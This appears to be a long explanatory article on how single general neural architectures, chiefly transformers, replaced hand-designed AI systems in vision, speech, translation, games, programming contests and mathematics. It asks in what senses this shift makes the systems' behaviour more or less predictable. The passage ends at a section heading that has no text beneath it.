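# From hand-designed to single-architecture AI systems, and whether the shift makes their behaviour more predictable

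## What do "hand-designed", "single-architecture" and "predictable" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that perform tasks such as naming the objects in a photograph, translating a sentence or steering a robot arm. For decades engineers built each program for one task and specified by hand what it should look for and in what order it should work. Since about 2012 a few general designs of neural network have replaced these programs in one field after another, and since 2017 most of the replacements have used one design, the transformer. A neural network is a program that computes its output using a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

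A shared design helps a mechanic who knows one diesel engine predict how another will behave. It may help less with neural networks, because two networks with the same design can differ in everything they learned in training. People may also mean quite different things when they call a system "predictable". Image classification is a good place to begin, because hand-designed programs and neural networks competed on the same task.

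### Two ways to build an image classifier

Around 2010, many image classifiers used a method called "bag of features". *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) describes it stage by stage. The program first uses a detector to find keypoints, often a few thousand, which are places such as corners and blobs that stand out from their surroundings. It then computes a descriptor for each keypoint. The most popular descriptor, SIFT (Scale Invariant Feature Transform), divides the area around the keypoint into a 4 by 4 grid and measures how strongly the brightness in each cell changes in each of 8 directions, which gives 128 numbers.

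Beforehand, the engineers run a clustering program over the descriptors of all the training images and keep the centre of each cluster as a "visual word", perhaps 100,000 in a large system. The classifier replaces each descriptor in a new image with the nearest visual word and counts how often each word occurs, without recording where in the image it appeared. A simple learning program then uses these counts to label the image.

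The clusters and the final learner come from data, so "hand-designed" is a matter of degree. It means that people specified the features, rules or processing stages for one task. Their judgement about what matters in an image could be wrong. O'Hara and Draper describe a film-search system that struggled to match two similar shots from *Run Lola Run*. Its detector picked no points in the concrete pavement and facades, which left about half of the image area unsampled, although the blank areas were a useful clue. In a later test by other researchers, points picked at random worked better than those the detectors chose, provided there were enough of them.

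*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) replaced keypoints, descriptors and visual words with a single neural network. Its input is the red, green and blue values of a 224 by 224 pixel image, and it has eight layers of weights. The first layer slides 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, across the image. The following layers combine the results, and the last gives a probability for each of 1,000 kinds of object. Nobody wrote the filters. The network's 60 million weights started out random, and a program trained them on 1.2 million labelled photographs. For each batch of photographs, the program calculated how the error depended on each weight, then shifted every weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error. Training one network to go from raw input to final output, with no stage in between that a person specified,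 is called end-to-end learning.

A variant of the network won the 2012 round of a yearly image-recognition contest. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, the network's creators recalled that most vision researchers had believed a vision system needed to be "carefully hand-designed".

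The network's designers still made many choices by hand, including the number of layers and the size of the filters. Sliding the same filter over the whole image also builds in an assumption, mostly correct in their view, that nearby pixels belong together and that a feature worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in another. Researchers call such a built-in preference for some solutions over others an inductive bias. The designers also had to spread the network over two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, which influenced the wiring between layers.

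One thing the older recipe offered was a decision that anyone could trace, at least when the final learner was linear. The score for "dog" is then a plain sum,

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_K h_K,

where h_k is the share of the image's features that fall under visual word k, and w_k is the weight that the learner has given that word for dogs. Each product is one word's contribution. *Approximating CNNs* shows that hand-written features are not what makes this possible. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), to give the full title, a neural network computes the features of each small patch, a linear classifier turns them into evidence for each kind of object, and an average over the patches gives the answer. One can read off exactly how much each patch added. How the network got from the pixels of a patch to its features is as obscure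 as in any other deep network.

### Architecture, weights, data and the software around them

People use "model" to mean several things that the later argument has to distinguish. The architecture is the fixed layout of a network's computation, meaning the number of layers, what each one computes and how they connect. The weights are the numbers that training puts into that layout, and they depend on the training data. Ordinary software around the trained network passes it inputs, filters its outputs and may let it use tools.

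Systems with the same architecture can perform very differently if they are trained on different data. *SUAVE* (Syed, Mercat and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a robot controller that shared an architecture and all settings and differed only in training data. One version learned only from demonstrations of the tasks it would be tested on. Others were first trained more broadly, on video of robots or on a mixture of robot and human video. On a real robot arm, this earlier training more than doubled the scores, and it roughly tripled them when the team changed the lighting, added clutter or swapped in unfamiliar objects. The team trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the gap, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

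The software around a model can also mislead people about what the system will do. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, meaning they gave it a second, smaller round of training. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that players found inputs that made the game discuss any topic. Anyone who judged the game by its purpose would have expected it to tell stories, but it gave players general access to GPT-3.

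### How a transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 37,000 in the English–German version. A table holds a learned vector, a list of 512 numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. The network adds a second vector to this one to mark the token's position in the text, because the computation could not otherwise take account of word order.

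Then comes attention, the step in which tokens draw information from one another. From each token's vector the network computes three new ones, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying it with three learned tables of weights. It compares a token's query with the key of every token in the sequence by multiplying them number by number and adding up. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive shares that sum to one, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for the token is the sum of all the values, each weighted by its share. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables Q, K and V, and with d_k for the length of a key, the whole step is

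Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

Dividing by √d_k keeps long vectors from producing scores so large that softmax's gradients are close to zero, which would hinder training. In "the ferry was late because its engine failed", a trained network might give "ferry" a large share in the new vector for "its". The original transformer runs eight such comparisons in parallel, each with its own weights.

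After attention, a small feed-forward network processes every token's vector separately, with the same weights at each position:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

Here x is the vector and the other letters stand for learned weights. An attention step and a feed-forward step make up one layer, and each step adds its result to its input instead of overwriting it. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers to process the source sentence and six more to generate the translation. Many later models keep only the generating half. After the final layer, the network turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

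The tokens in these steps don't have to be words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into 16-by-16-pixel squares, turned each square's pixel values into a vector with one learned multiplication, and fed the row of vectors to a nearly unmodified transformer. A 224-by-224-pixel picture becomes 196 squares. They built in knowledge about the two-dimensional layout of images only when cutting the squares and when adapting the position vectors to pictures of another size. The network has to learn from data which squares are adjacent.

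For sound, *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) describes tokenisation as turning a continuous signal into discrete units that match the input format of a language model. Meituan's LongCat Team built a tokeniser that works at 12.5 steps a second, so a minute of speech takes 750 steps (*LongCat-Next*, 2026).

Turning robot movements into tokens takes a little more arithmetic. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a system trained on 604 tasks with a single set of weights. Its text tokens are numbered from 0 to 31,999. A joint torque is continuous, so the program scales it to the range from −1 to 1, divides that range into 1,024 equal bins and numbers the bins from 32,000 to 33,023. To act, the network produces tokens one at a time, and the program converts them back into torques for the motors. Many tasks begin with similar inputs, so Reed and colleagues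 usually started a test by feeding in part of a successful demonstration to identify the task.

In *SUAVE*, language, video and movement share one sequence, in which the program blanks out some tokens and the transformer fills them in. With the same weights, the transformer can predict what the camera will see by filling in a future video frame, or control the robot by filling in actions. People still chose the limits of the coding, though. Syed and colleagues set the range of each movement by the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data and cut off whatever lies beyond, so their robot cannot move outside that range, however it is trained.

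"Single-architecture" therefore describes the core of these systems better than the converters around it. LongCat-Next has a shared transformer but a separate converter for each kind of data, and the converter that makes image tokens for SUAVE is a convolutional network, the sliding-filter kind from 2012.

### What exactly has become common

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines two terms that most later writing on this shift has to address. Homogenisation is the spread of the same methods across many applications. Emergence means that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". In the paper's history of AI, both increase together.

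| Stage | What applications came to share | What began to emerge from training |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | the learning algorithm, for example logistic regression | how to do the task |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | the architecture, for example the convolutional network | the features that the decision rests on |
| Foundation models, from the end of 2018 | the trained model itself, for example GPT-3 | whole functions, such as picking up a task from a written prompt |

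A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The bag-of-features classifier belongs in the top row because people wrote its features, although its learner was generic. The 2012 network belongs in the middle row. AI Dungeon belongs in the bottom row because it ran on the weights of a model that other companies also used.

Sharing an architecture is different from sharing a trained model. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, point out that a foundation model need not be a transformer. They also cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a transformer trained for one prediction problem and not as a basis for others. The word "emergence" has a broad and a narrow sense. Bommasani and colleagues use it for everything a system learned instead of receiving from a programmer. Other researchers use "emergent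 ability" more narrowly, for an ability that appears at some scale and was not visible in smaller models. GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from a prompt is emergent in both senses, since nobody had trained for it or expected it.

Bommasani and colleagues find the combination worrying. Every system adapted from a foundation model inherits the model's flaws, and because its abilities emerged, nobody has a full list of those flaws. By contrast, when thousands of programs share a hand-written component, an engineer can read what it is supposed to do. The argument is strong for a shared trained model, because the same weights are copied from product to product, but it does not automatically apply to a shared architecture. Two companies that train transformers on different data share no weights, and we can find out only by measurement whether their models have the same flaws.

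### Four kinds of prediction

The most careful definition of "predictable" comes from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which defines it as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators of AI systems, such as performance and safety. This definition covers anything from a single query today to the state of the whole field in several years, so it helps to divide it further when comparing hand-designed with general systems.

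"Predictable" can mean that developers can forecast a model's abilities before training it, from quantities such as the amount of data and computing power. Companies want these forecasts before they spend heavily on training.

Explaining behaviour from a model's internals is different from predicting it. The linear sum above provides such an explanation for one kind of classifier. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* separates explanation from prediction using the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel. In that case, what matters is whether anyone could have foreseen the failure, and explaining it afterwards does not settle that. The distinction is fair, but a correct account of the mechanism also allows predictions about inputs that nobody has tried, so explanation belongs in the comparison.

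Developers also need to know what a change will affect. An engineer who replaces the descriptor in a bag-of-features classifier knows that they must rebuild the visual words and retrain the final learner, but can keep the keypoint detector. The effect on accuracy is less certain; O'Hara and Draper remark that researchers had never tried many of the plausible combinations of stages. Fine-tuning a general model, by contrast, typically changes weights that many of its tasks share, and the engineer can't tell from the network's layout what will stay the same.

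The last kind concerns many systems at once. Suppose that 100 systems each handle one case per round and err in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, an average of one system errs per round, and more than five err together in about one round in 2,000. If all 100 are copies of one model and face the same case, the average is still one error per round, but on average all 100 systems fail in one round out of 100 and none fails in the other 99. Testing the systems one by one would not reveal this difference.

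That example depends on the distinction between average-case regularity and worst-case guarantees, which applies to all four kinds. An average-case statement gives the expected error over inputs from some source, while a worst-case guarantee covers every input in a defined set. The 2012 network had an average error of 15.3%, but nobody can tell from this figure which photographs it gets wrong. Testing every possible input is impossible in practice because an input picture consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values.

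Forecasting where a system will succeed is a goal between these two, and it may be more practical. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates it with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%, on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. One car's failures closely follow the bends, so its owner can keep it on straight roads. Another's depend on the fog. A good forecast for two others requires both factors, and for the last two any pattern is complicated, if there is one. The paper calls for such forecasts on the grounds that full verification, meaning proof that every journey will succeed, is no longer feasible for general-purpose systems, and that average accuracy is no longer sufficient.

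An architecture can provide some modest worst-case guarantees. When a transformer generates text, a mask blocks attention to later positions, so a prediction cannot depend on the tokens that come after it, whatever the weights are. The bag-of-features design guarantees that two images with the same histogram get the same label, even if one is a scrambled version of the other, which is a defect. These guarantees concern which information can affect the output. Whether a model will give dangerous advice depends on its weights, so no one can determine it from the architecture alone.

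A system can become more predictable in one of these respects and less so in another. Ganguli and colleagues argue this about large language models. A fitted formula, called a scaling law, closely predicts a model's loss (its average prediction error) from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. But particular abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, and because users can type anything, some abilities stay unknown until someone asks for them. They compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a given day. They expected the predictable loss to encourage companies to build ever larger models without being sure what the models they released could do.

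## Where has one general architecture replaced hand-designed systems?

Neural networks have replaced hand-designed systems in speech recognition, translation, board games, competitive programming and mathematics, as they did in image classification, though at different times and to different degrees. In most of these fields, people kept some hand-built parts around the network, usually a search procedure or a checking tool. The first network to beat the hand-designed system was often not a transformer.

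### Speech recognition

*Improving End-to-End Models For Speech Recognition* (Sainath and Wu, 2017) describes the three separately trained, often hand-designed models behind Google's voice search. An acoustic model turned slices of sound into phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. A pronunciation model, essentially a hand-written dictionary, turned strings of phonemes into words. A language model then gave each string of words a probability, so that the system would prefer "two tickets to Leeds" to "too tickets two leads". The acoustic model was often a neural network, but according to *Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (2015), the dominant approach still needed hand-crafted dictionaries and several stages of training to make the components work together.

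Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, replaced all three with a single recurrent network, which works through a sequence step by step and carries forward a memory of earlier steps. One part encodes the sound, an attention step selects the stretch of sound that matters for the next piece of text, and another part writes that piece. The team trained all the parts together on 15 million transcribed utterances, about 12,500 hours of speech.

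Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On about 14,800 voice searches, the new system had a rate of 5.6%, compared with 6.7% for Google's conventional system. On dictation, the rates were 4.1% and 5%. The simplest version of the merged network had a rate of 9.2%, much worse than the conventional system, and caught up only after a series of changes to its structure and training. Among the training changes, the largest gain came from making the network directly minimise the expected number of word errors, which cut the rate from 6.7% to 5.8%.

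The last 0.2 points came from a component of the old kind. The network proposes several transcripts, and a separate 80-gigabyte language model, which engineers built from sequences of up to five words in a large body of text, helps to choose among them. For a transcript y of a recording x,

score(y) = log P(y | x) + λ log P_LM(y) + γ · len(y).

Here P(y | x) is the network's probability for the transcript, P_LM(y) is the language model's, and len(y) is the number of words. Engineers tune λ and γ on separate recordings. The length term offsets the language model's tendency to assign higher probability to transcripts that leave words out. Engineers also partly designed the network's input, which consisted of 80 numbers per slice of sound, each giving the strength of one frequency band.

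If the old system kept getting a surname wrong, an engineer could check whether the name was in the pronunciation dictionary and add it. Sainath and Wu concede that their network could not learn the spelling of rare words such as proper nouns, which the dictionary had supplied. The network also could not yet transcribe in real time, and it did worse than the production system on live traffic. So the 2017 result was an improvement on test recordings, and a more limited one than the headline figure suggests. Transformers came later. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, is a fairly standard transformer trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Its input is still a set of 80 frequency bands.

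### Vision

Computer vision went through two replacements. The first came in 2012, when a convolutional network beat hand-written features by a wide margin. For most of the following decade, researchers considered convolutions indispensable. Quanta Magazine's 2022 article *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* describes how Alexey Dosovitskiy, who was working on convolutional networks at Google, saw transformers displace the standard tools for nearly every language task and wondered whether they would work on images.

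Vision transformers overtook convolutional networks at image classification, by a small margin at first. The best vision transformer of 2020 correctly classified 88.55% of ImageNet images on its first guess, compared with about 88.5% for the best convolutional network. Larger vision transformers soon passed 90%. Quanta Magazine reported that at the start of 2022 an updated vision transformer ranked second on ImageNet, behind a hybrid of transformer and convolutions, and that purely convolutional networks barely reached the top ten. The transformers needed much more computation in pretraining to reach these results.

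After the 2012 network, people no longer had a list of the visual words that made up a decision. With the vision transformer, they also could no longer use the network's layout to narrow down where in the image an early feature came from. In a convolutional network, each unit in the first layer responds to one small patch, so an engineer knows from the layout alone which pixels can affect it. Maithra Raghu's group at Google compared the two designs layer by layer and found that the vision transformer connects distant parts of the picture from the very first layer.

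### Translation

Google Translate and most of its competitors once used phrase tables. A program went through millions of human-translated sentences, matched the corresponding words, and stored pairs of short phrases with a probability for each. A language model scored how natural the output sounded, another component penalized changes in word order, and a search program looked for the combination of phrases with the best weighted total of these scores. Although the numbers came from data, people had chosen the components.

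In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained one recurrent network to translate English sentences into French. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A phrase-based system scored 33.3. Using the network to re-rank the phrase-based system's 1,000 best candidates scored higher than either system alone, at 36.5.

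In 2016, Google replaced its phrase-based translation system with a neural one. Human raters had found that the neural system made about 60% fewer errors on average when translating simple, isolated sentences. The original transformer followed in 2017 and beat the best earlier English–German results by more than 2 BLEU points. These networks could only translate, whereas later general language models handle translation as one of many tasks. The yearly WMT translation evaluation included several of these general models in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked at or near the top for most of the 11 language pairs.

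If a phrase-based system translated "bank" as a riverside, anyone could look up the phrase pair and its probability, and delete the pair if it was wrong. Attention weights, which show which source words a neural network draws on for each word it produces, are a less reliable way to trace errors. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles found in 2017 that these weights sometimes differed greatly from the real correspondence between words. They also found that neural systems trained on one kind of text could produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source when given another kind. Phrase-based systems tended to leave unknown words untranslated in such cases, which looks worse but is easier to notice.

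Some hand-built search remained here too. Google's 2016 system kept several partial translations as it worked and dropped the weakest. Its engineers added correction terms to keep it from favouring short translations or skipping parts of the source.

### Board games

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched 100 to 200 million positions a second. It scored them with an evaluation function of about 8,000 features, such as king safety or a rook on an open file. Its builders and the grandmasters who advised them set most of the features' values by hand, but nobody managed to write a comparably good evaluation function for Go.

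AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind presented in 2016, learned to evaluate Go positions. One convolutional network suggested moves and another estimated who was winning. A hand-designed procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used both to decide which continuations to explore. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, then beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. It still relied on human games for its first round of training and on some hand-written input features, such as whether a group of stones could escape capture. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the stones' positions and the rules. It learned by playing against itself and won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

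AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm and architecture for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, though DeepMind trained a separate set of weights for each game. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading hand-designed chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, while searching about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. MuZero (2019) also learned to predict the consequences of moves, so it could search without access to the rules. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games, and the same method set records on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

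An engineer could in principle split Deep Blue's evaluation of a position into material, king safety and other factors. AlphaZero's network evaluates a position with a single number, but its search tree consists of real positions, so a chess player can step through its predicted line of play. MuZero's search tree consists of vectors that its network computes, and training does not force these vectors to correspond to board positions.

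Chess programmers have kept much of the old hand-designed system. Stockfish adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions in 2020 and dropped its hand-written evaluation in 2024, but people still design its fast search. In 2024, a DeepMind team trained a transformer that plays fast games at grandmaster level without search. It learned from positions that Stockfish had scored, so its training data still depended on a hand-built search.

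### Competitive programming

In programming contests, competitors write programs that must pass hidden tests within limits on time and memory. Early AI entrants generated programs in bulk. DeepMind's AlphaCode produced up to a million per problem, and a hand-engineered procedure picked ten to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares that approach with a more general one. Its evidence is unusually direct because all the models it compares came from one company and one line of development.

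OpenAI trained a language model, o1, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for school students, it trained o1 further on programming and combined it with a hand-designed strategy. The resulting system was called o1-ioi.

- It split each problem into its subtasks and generated 10,000 programs for each.
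- It had the model write 256 random test inputs, and checked these with further programs that the model had written.
- It grouped together the programs that gave identical outputs on all the tests.
- It scored the groups with a learned quality estimate and penalties for failed tests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask.

OpenAI's engineers had tuned the penalties on earlier olympiads. They gave their later model, o3, the plain problem statement. It generated 1,024 programs per problem, and the engineers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation.

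| System | Programs submitted per problem | IOI 2024 score (of 600; gold at about 360) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50, by the hand-designed strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | up to 10,000, no selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50, by amount of computation | 395.64 |

Plain o1 had a rating of 1673 on Codeforces, a programming contest website. The extra training on programming raised it to 1807, discarding programs that failed the public example tests raised it to 2092, and the rest of the contest strategy raised it to 2214. The later model o3 reached 2724 without any of these procedures. It also did much better than o1 at repairing real software, where OpenAI used no contest strategy for either model.

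This is good evidence that more training helped more than the engineers' strategy did. It is weaker evidence that the strategy had become useless, because OpenAI did not report o3's score with the strategy added. The olympiad comparison is also imperfect because o1-ioi competed live and o3 tried the problems afterwards, although the contest took place after o3's training data ended. Generating 1,024 attempts and keeping the longest is also a human decision, though a much simpler one.

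Other developers kept using such strategies. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) grouped, ranked and rotated submissions to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, to a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes up to 50 rounds of 40 candidates for each subtask, in which the model receives the judge's verdicts from earlier rounds. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) adds another loop of generating and correcting for the 2025 and 2026 contests. Hand-built selection seems to help most when the model is not the strongest available. It is hard to tell whether the leading companies have stopped using it because, as Samadi and colleagues point out, they often do not disclose their contest methods.

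Every o1-ioi submission could be traced to its group, score and penalties. o3 did part of the checking in its written reasoning. For problems where an answer is hard to check, it often wrote a slow but simple solution and compared its outputs with those of the fast one, which OpenAI had not programmed it to do. People can read this comparison in the transcript. But o1-ioi ran its tests every time, while people cannot tell from o3's design whether it will make the comparison on the next problem.

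### Mathematics

The leading systems for olympiad mathematics in 2024 were specialised. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry paired a language model with a hand-written deduction engine for plane geometry. The engine derived whatever followed from the given points and lines, and when that wasn't enough, the language model proposed an extra point or line. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, against 10 for the best earlier program. AlphaProof used AlphaZero's learning method to search for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. Together, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one point short of gold, and took up to three days on some problems.

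A year later an OpenAI language model scored 35 points on the new problems. It worked in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool, in two sessions of four and a half hours like the human contestants. The change of method matters more than the seven-point margin, which is only a rough comparison because the problems differ from year to year. Three former IMO medallists had to read and grade the OpenAI model's proofs, whereas Lean had checked AlphaProof's automatically.

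In *first proof submissions*, OpenAI says that its model that reached a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad was a general-purpose reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for the olympiad, and hints that several copies may have worked together. A later Decoder article, *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model*, puts it slightly differently, saying that OpenAI had optimised the model "very little" for the contest. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked how its architecture differed from earlier models and what data it had learned from, and OpenAI did not say. Google DeepMind reached the same score with a version of its general model Gemini and disclosed a little more. It had given the model a collection of good solutions and some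 general advice on olympiad problems.

In 2026 the models were used on research problems. In February, entrants in a challenge called First Proof had a week to put ten research questions to their AI systems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the systems solved more than half "with varying levels of autonomy". In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. In an email that Marcus printed in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport thought the most important news was that the model had worked without the intricate scaffolding of most earlier tools. He expected the scaffolding to return, around smaller and cheaper models tuned for mathematics.

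OpenAI's next results give mixed evidence. In August the company released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, ten results from an internal version of what it called its next major model, since released as GPT-6 Astra. On September 8 it announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity, a point at which the smooth solution breaks down. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents, copies of a model that work autonomously, took part under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to a company statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they needed about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on the Lean version.

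A month later the scaffolding had mostly gone. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after giving about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. A single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to the company's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two exceptions to the fixed procedure, including a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. So far this goes against Newport's forecast, at least at the company with the strongest results.

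The disclosures are better evidence of generality within mathematics than beyond it. One procedure worked across number theory, operator algebras and statistical physics, so the system was general within mathematics. Astra, the model behind the August results, was probably general beyond mathematics too, since it became an ordinary product. OpenAI calls the October model an "internal frontier model" and plans to release it, but has published no name, architecture or description of the training data. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck says in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* that its training methods are not specific to mathematics, but a model trained with general methods can still have had a great deal of mathematical training. The prompt is only partly public. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*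 reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts, while the blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line telling the model to resolve the problem even if it is "open".

These results use Lean again, but at a later stage. AlphaProof searched for its proofs in Lean, so the checker guided it throughout the search. In August and September, the models found the argument first and then translated it into Lean. The October release contains Lean versions of many proofs but not all, and the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew were among those without one. Mathematicians can see much less of how the model found its results, with summaries of its reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

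### How far the fields have converged

In December 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, posted a Twitter thread on what he called the "consolidation" of AI. When he started about a decade earlier, vision, speech, language and reinforcement learning were so far apart that he could not read papers across them, and many of the methods involved no machine learning. In the 2010s all of these fields moved to neural networks, but the network designs still varied. In the two years before the thread, he wrote, the fields had also converged on nearly the same design, a transformer that takes about 200 lines of code to define. Projects still differed mostly in their data and in how they turned a problem into a sequence of vectors and back. An improvement in one field could therefore be copied into the others almost at once.

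The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine a few months later were a little more careful. Neil Houlsby, one of the vision transformer's creators, thought that transformers or their descendants would probably replace convolutional networks. Atlas Wang of the University of Texas saw the potential for a universal design, but he noted that many new vision models still borrowed the best parts of convolutions and warned against assuming that the transformer would be the final model. All three worked with these networks and none gave a count, so their views are evidence of how the change looked from inside the field. Karpathy's description has held up well for language and speech, but it fits board games badly because AlphaZero and MuZero were convolutional and Stockfish uses a small, specialised network.

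The cases also differ in what their systems came to share, and this matters more for prediction than the name of the architecture.

| Field | What different uses came to share | What people still built around the network |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | the architecture | frequency-band input; in 2017 also a language model |
| Vision | the architecture | the cutting of pictures into squares |
| Translation | the trained model, once general language models took over | search among candidate translations |
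| Board games | the learning algorithm and the architecture, with new weights for each game | tree search |
| Competitive programming | the trained model | repeated attempts and a rule for choosing among them |
| Mathematics | the trained model, on OpenAI's account | teams of agents; checking in Lean |

Speech and translation systems no longer have components whose entries a person could read and correct one by one, and nothing has fully replaced them. In games and programming, people can no longer read the evaluation or selection rule, but they can still inspect some of what the system tried. Mathematics is best off in this respect, because a Lean proof is certain however obscure its origin. But that certainty covers only the finished proof and doesn't help predict which of the next 4,000 problems the model will solve.

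## Why do general architectures win?

The best-known answer comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on what people know about the task.

The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. If it halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 2^(t/2) times as much computation after t years, or about 2.8 times as much at the end of a three-year project and about 1,000 times as much after twenty years. Researchers plan on the shorter timescale, so they tend to treat computing power as fixed, which makes adding more of their own knowledge the obvious way to improve a program.

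Sutton grants that encoding human knowledge works at first. The gains later level off, partly because encoding knowledge takes time away from work on methods that use computation, and partly because the added knowledge complicates a program and makes it harder to scale up. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows, so a method based on them eventually overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton concludes that people should build in procedures for discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

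The evidence comes from chess, Go, speech and vision. In speech recognition, general methods were winning before neural networks succeeded. In a 1970s competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. One later development in vision also fits Sutton's essay. He wrote that modern vision networks used "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and a year later vision transformers dropped most of these built-in assumptions too.

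Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote notes on the essay, finds the record less one-sided. Deep Blue's builders based many of its evaluation features on expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost, and one rule about rooks and pawns was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach, if tried in 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. Sutton says only that general methods win "ultimately", so an engineer can't tell from the essay whether to expect the change in five years or fifty. Chips are also improving more slowly than they did, though Nielsen expected better hardware and larger budgets to keep the effect strong for several decades.

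The choice of cases also favours the conclusion. Operating systems and pocket calculators still run on explicit rules. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, quoted by Nielsen, says that standard networks were close to hopeless on some physics problems, such as simulating quarks on a grid, until researchers built in the symmetries of the theory. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind answered that the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This qualification seems right. An exact symmetry holds in every case, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a dog, so any rule about dogs will eventually be wrong.

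### Data, and where the knowledge went

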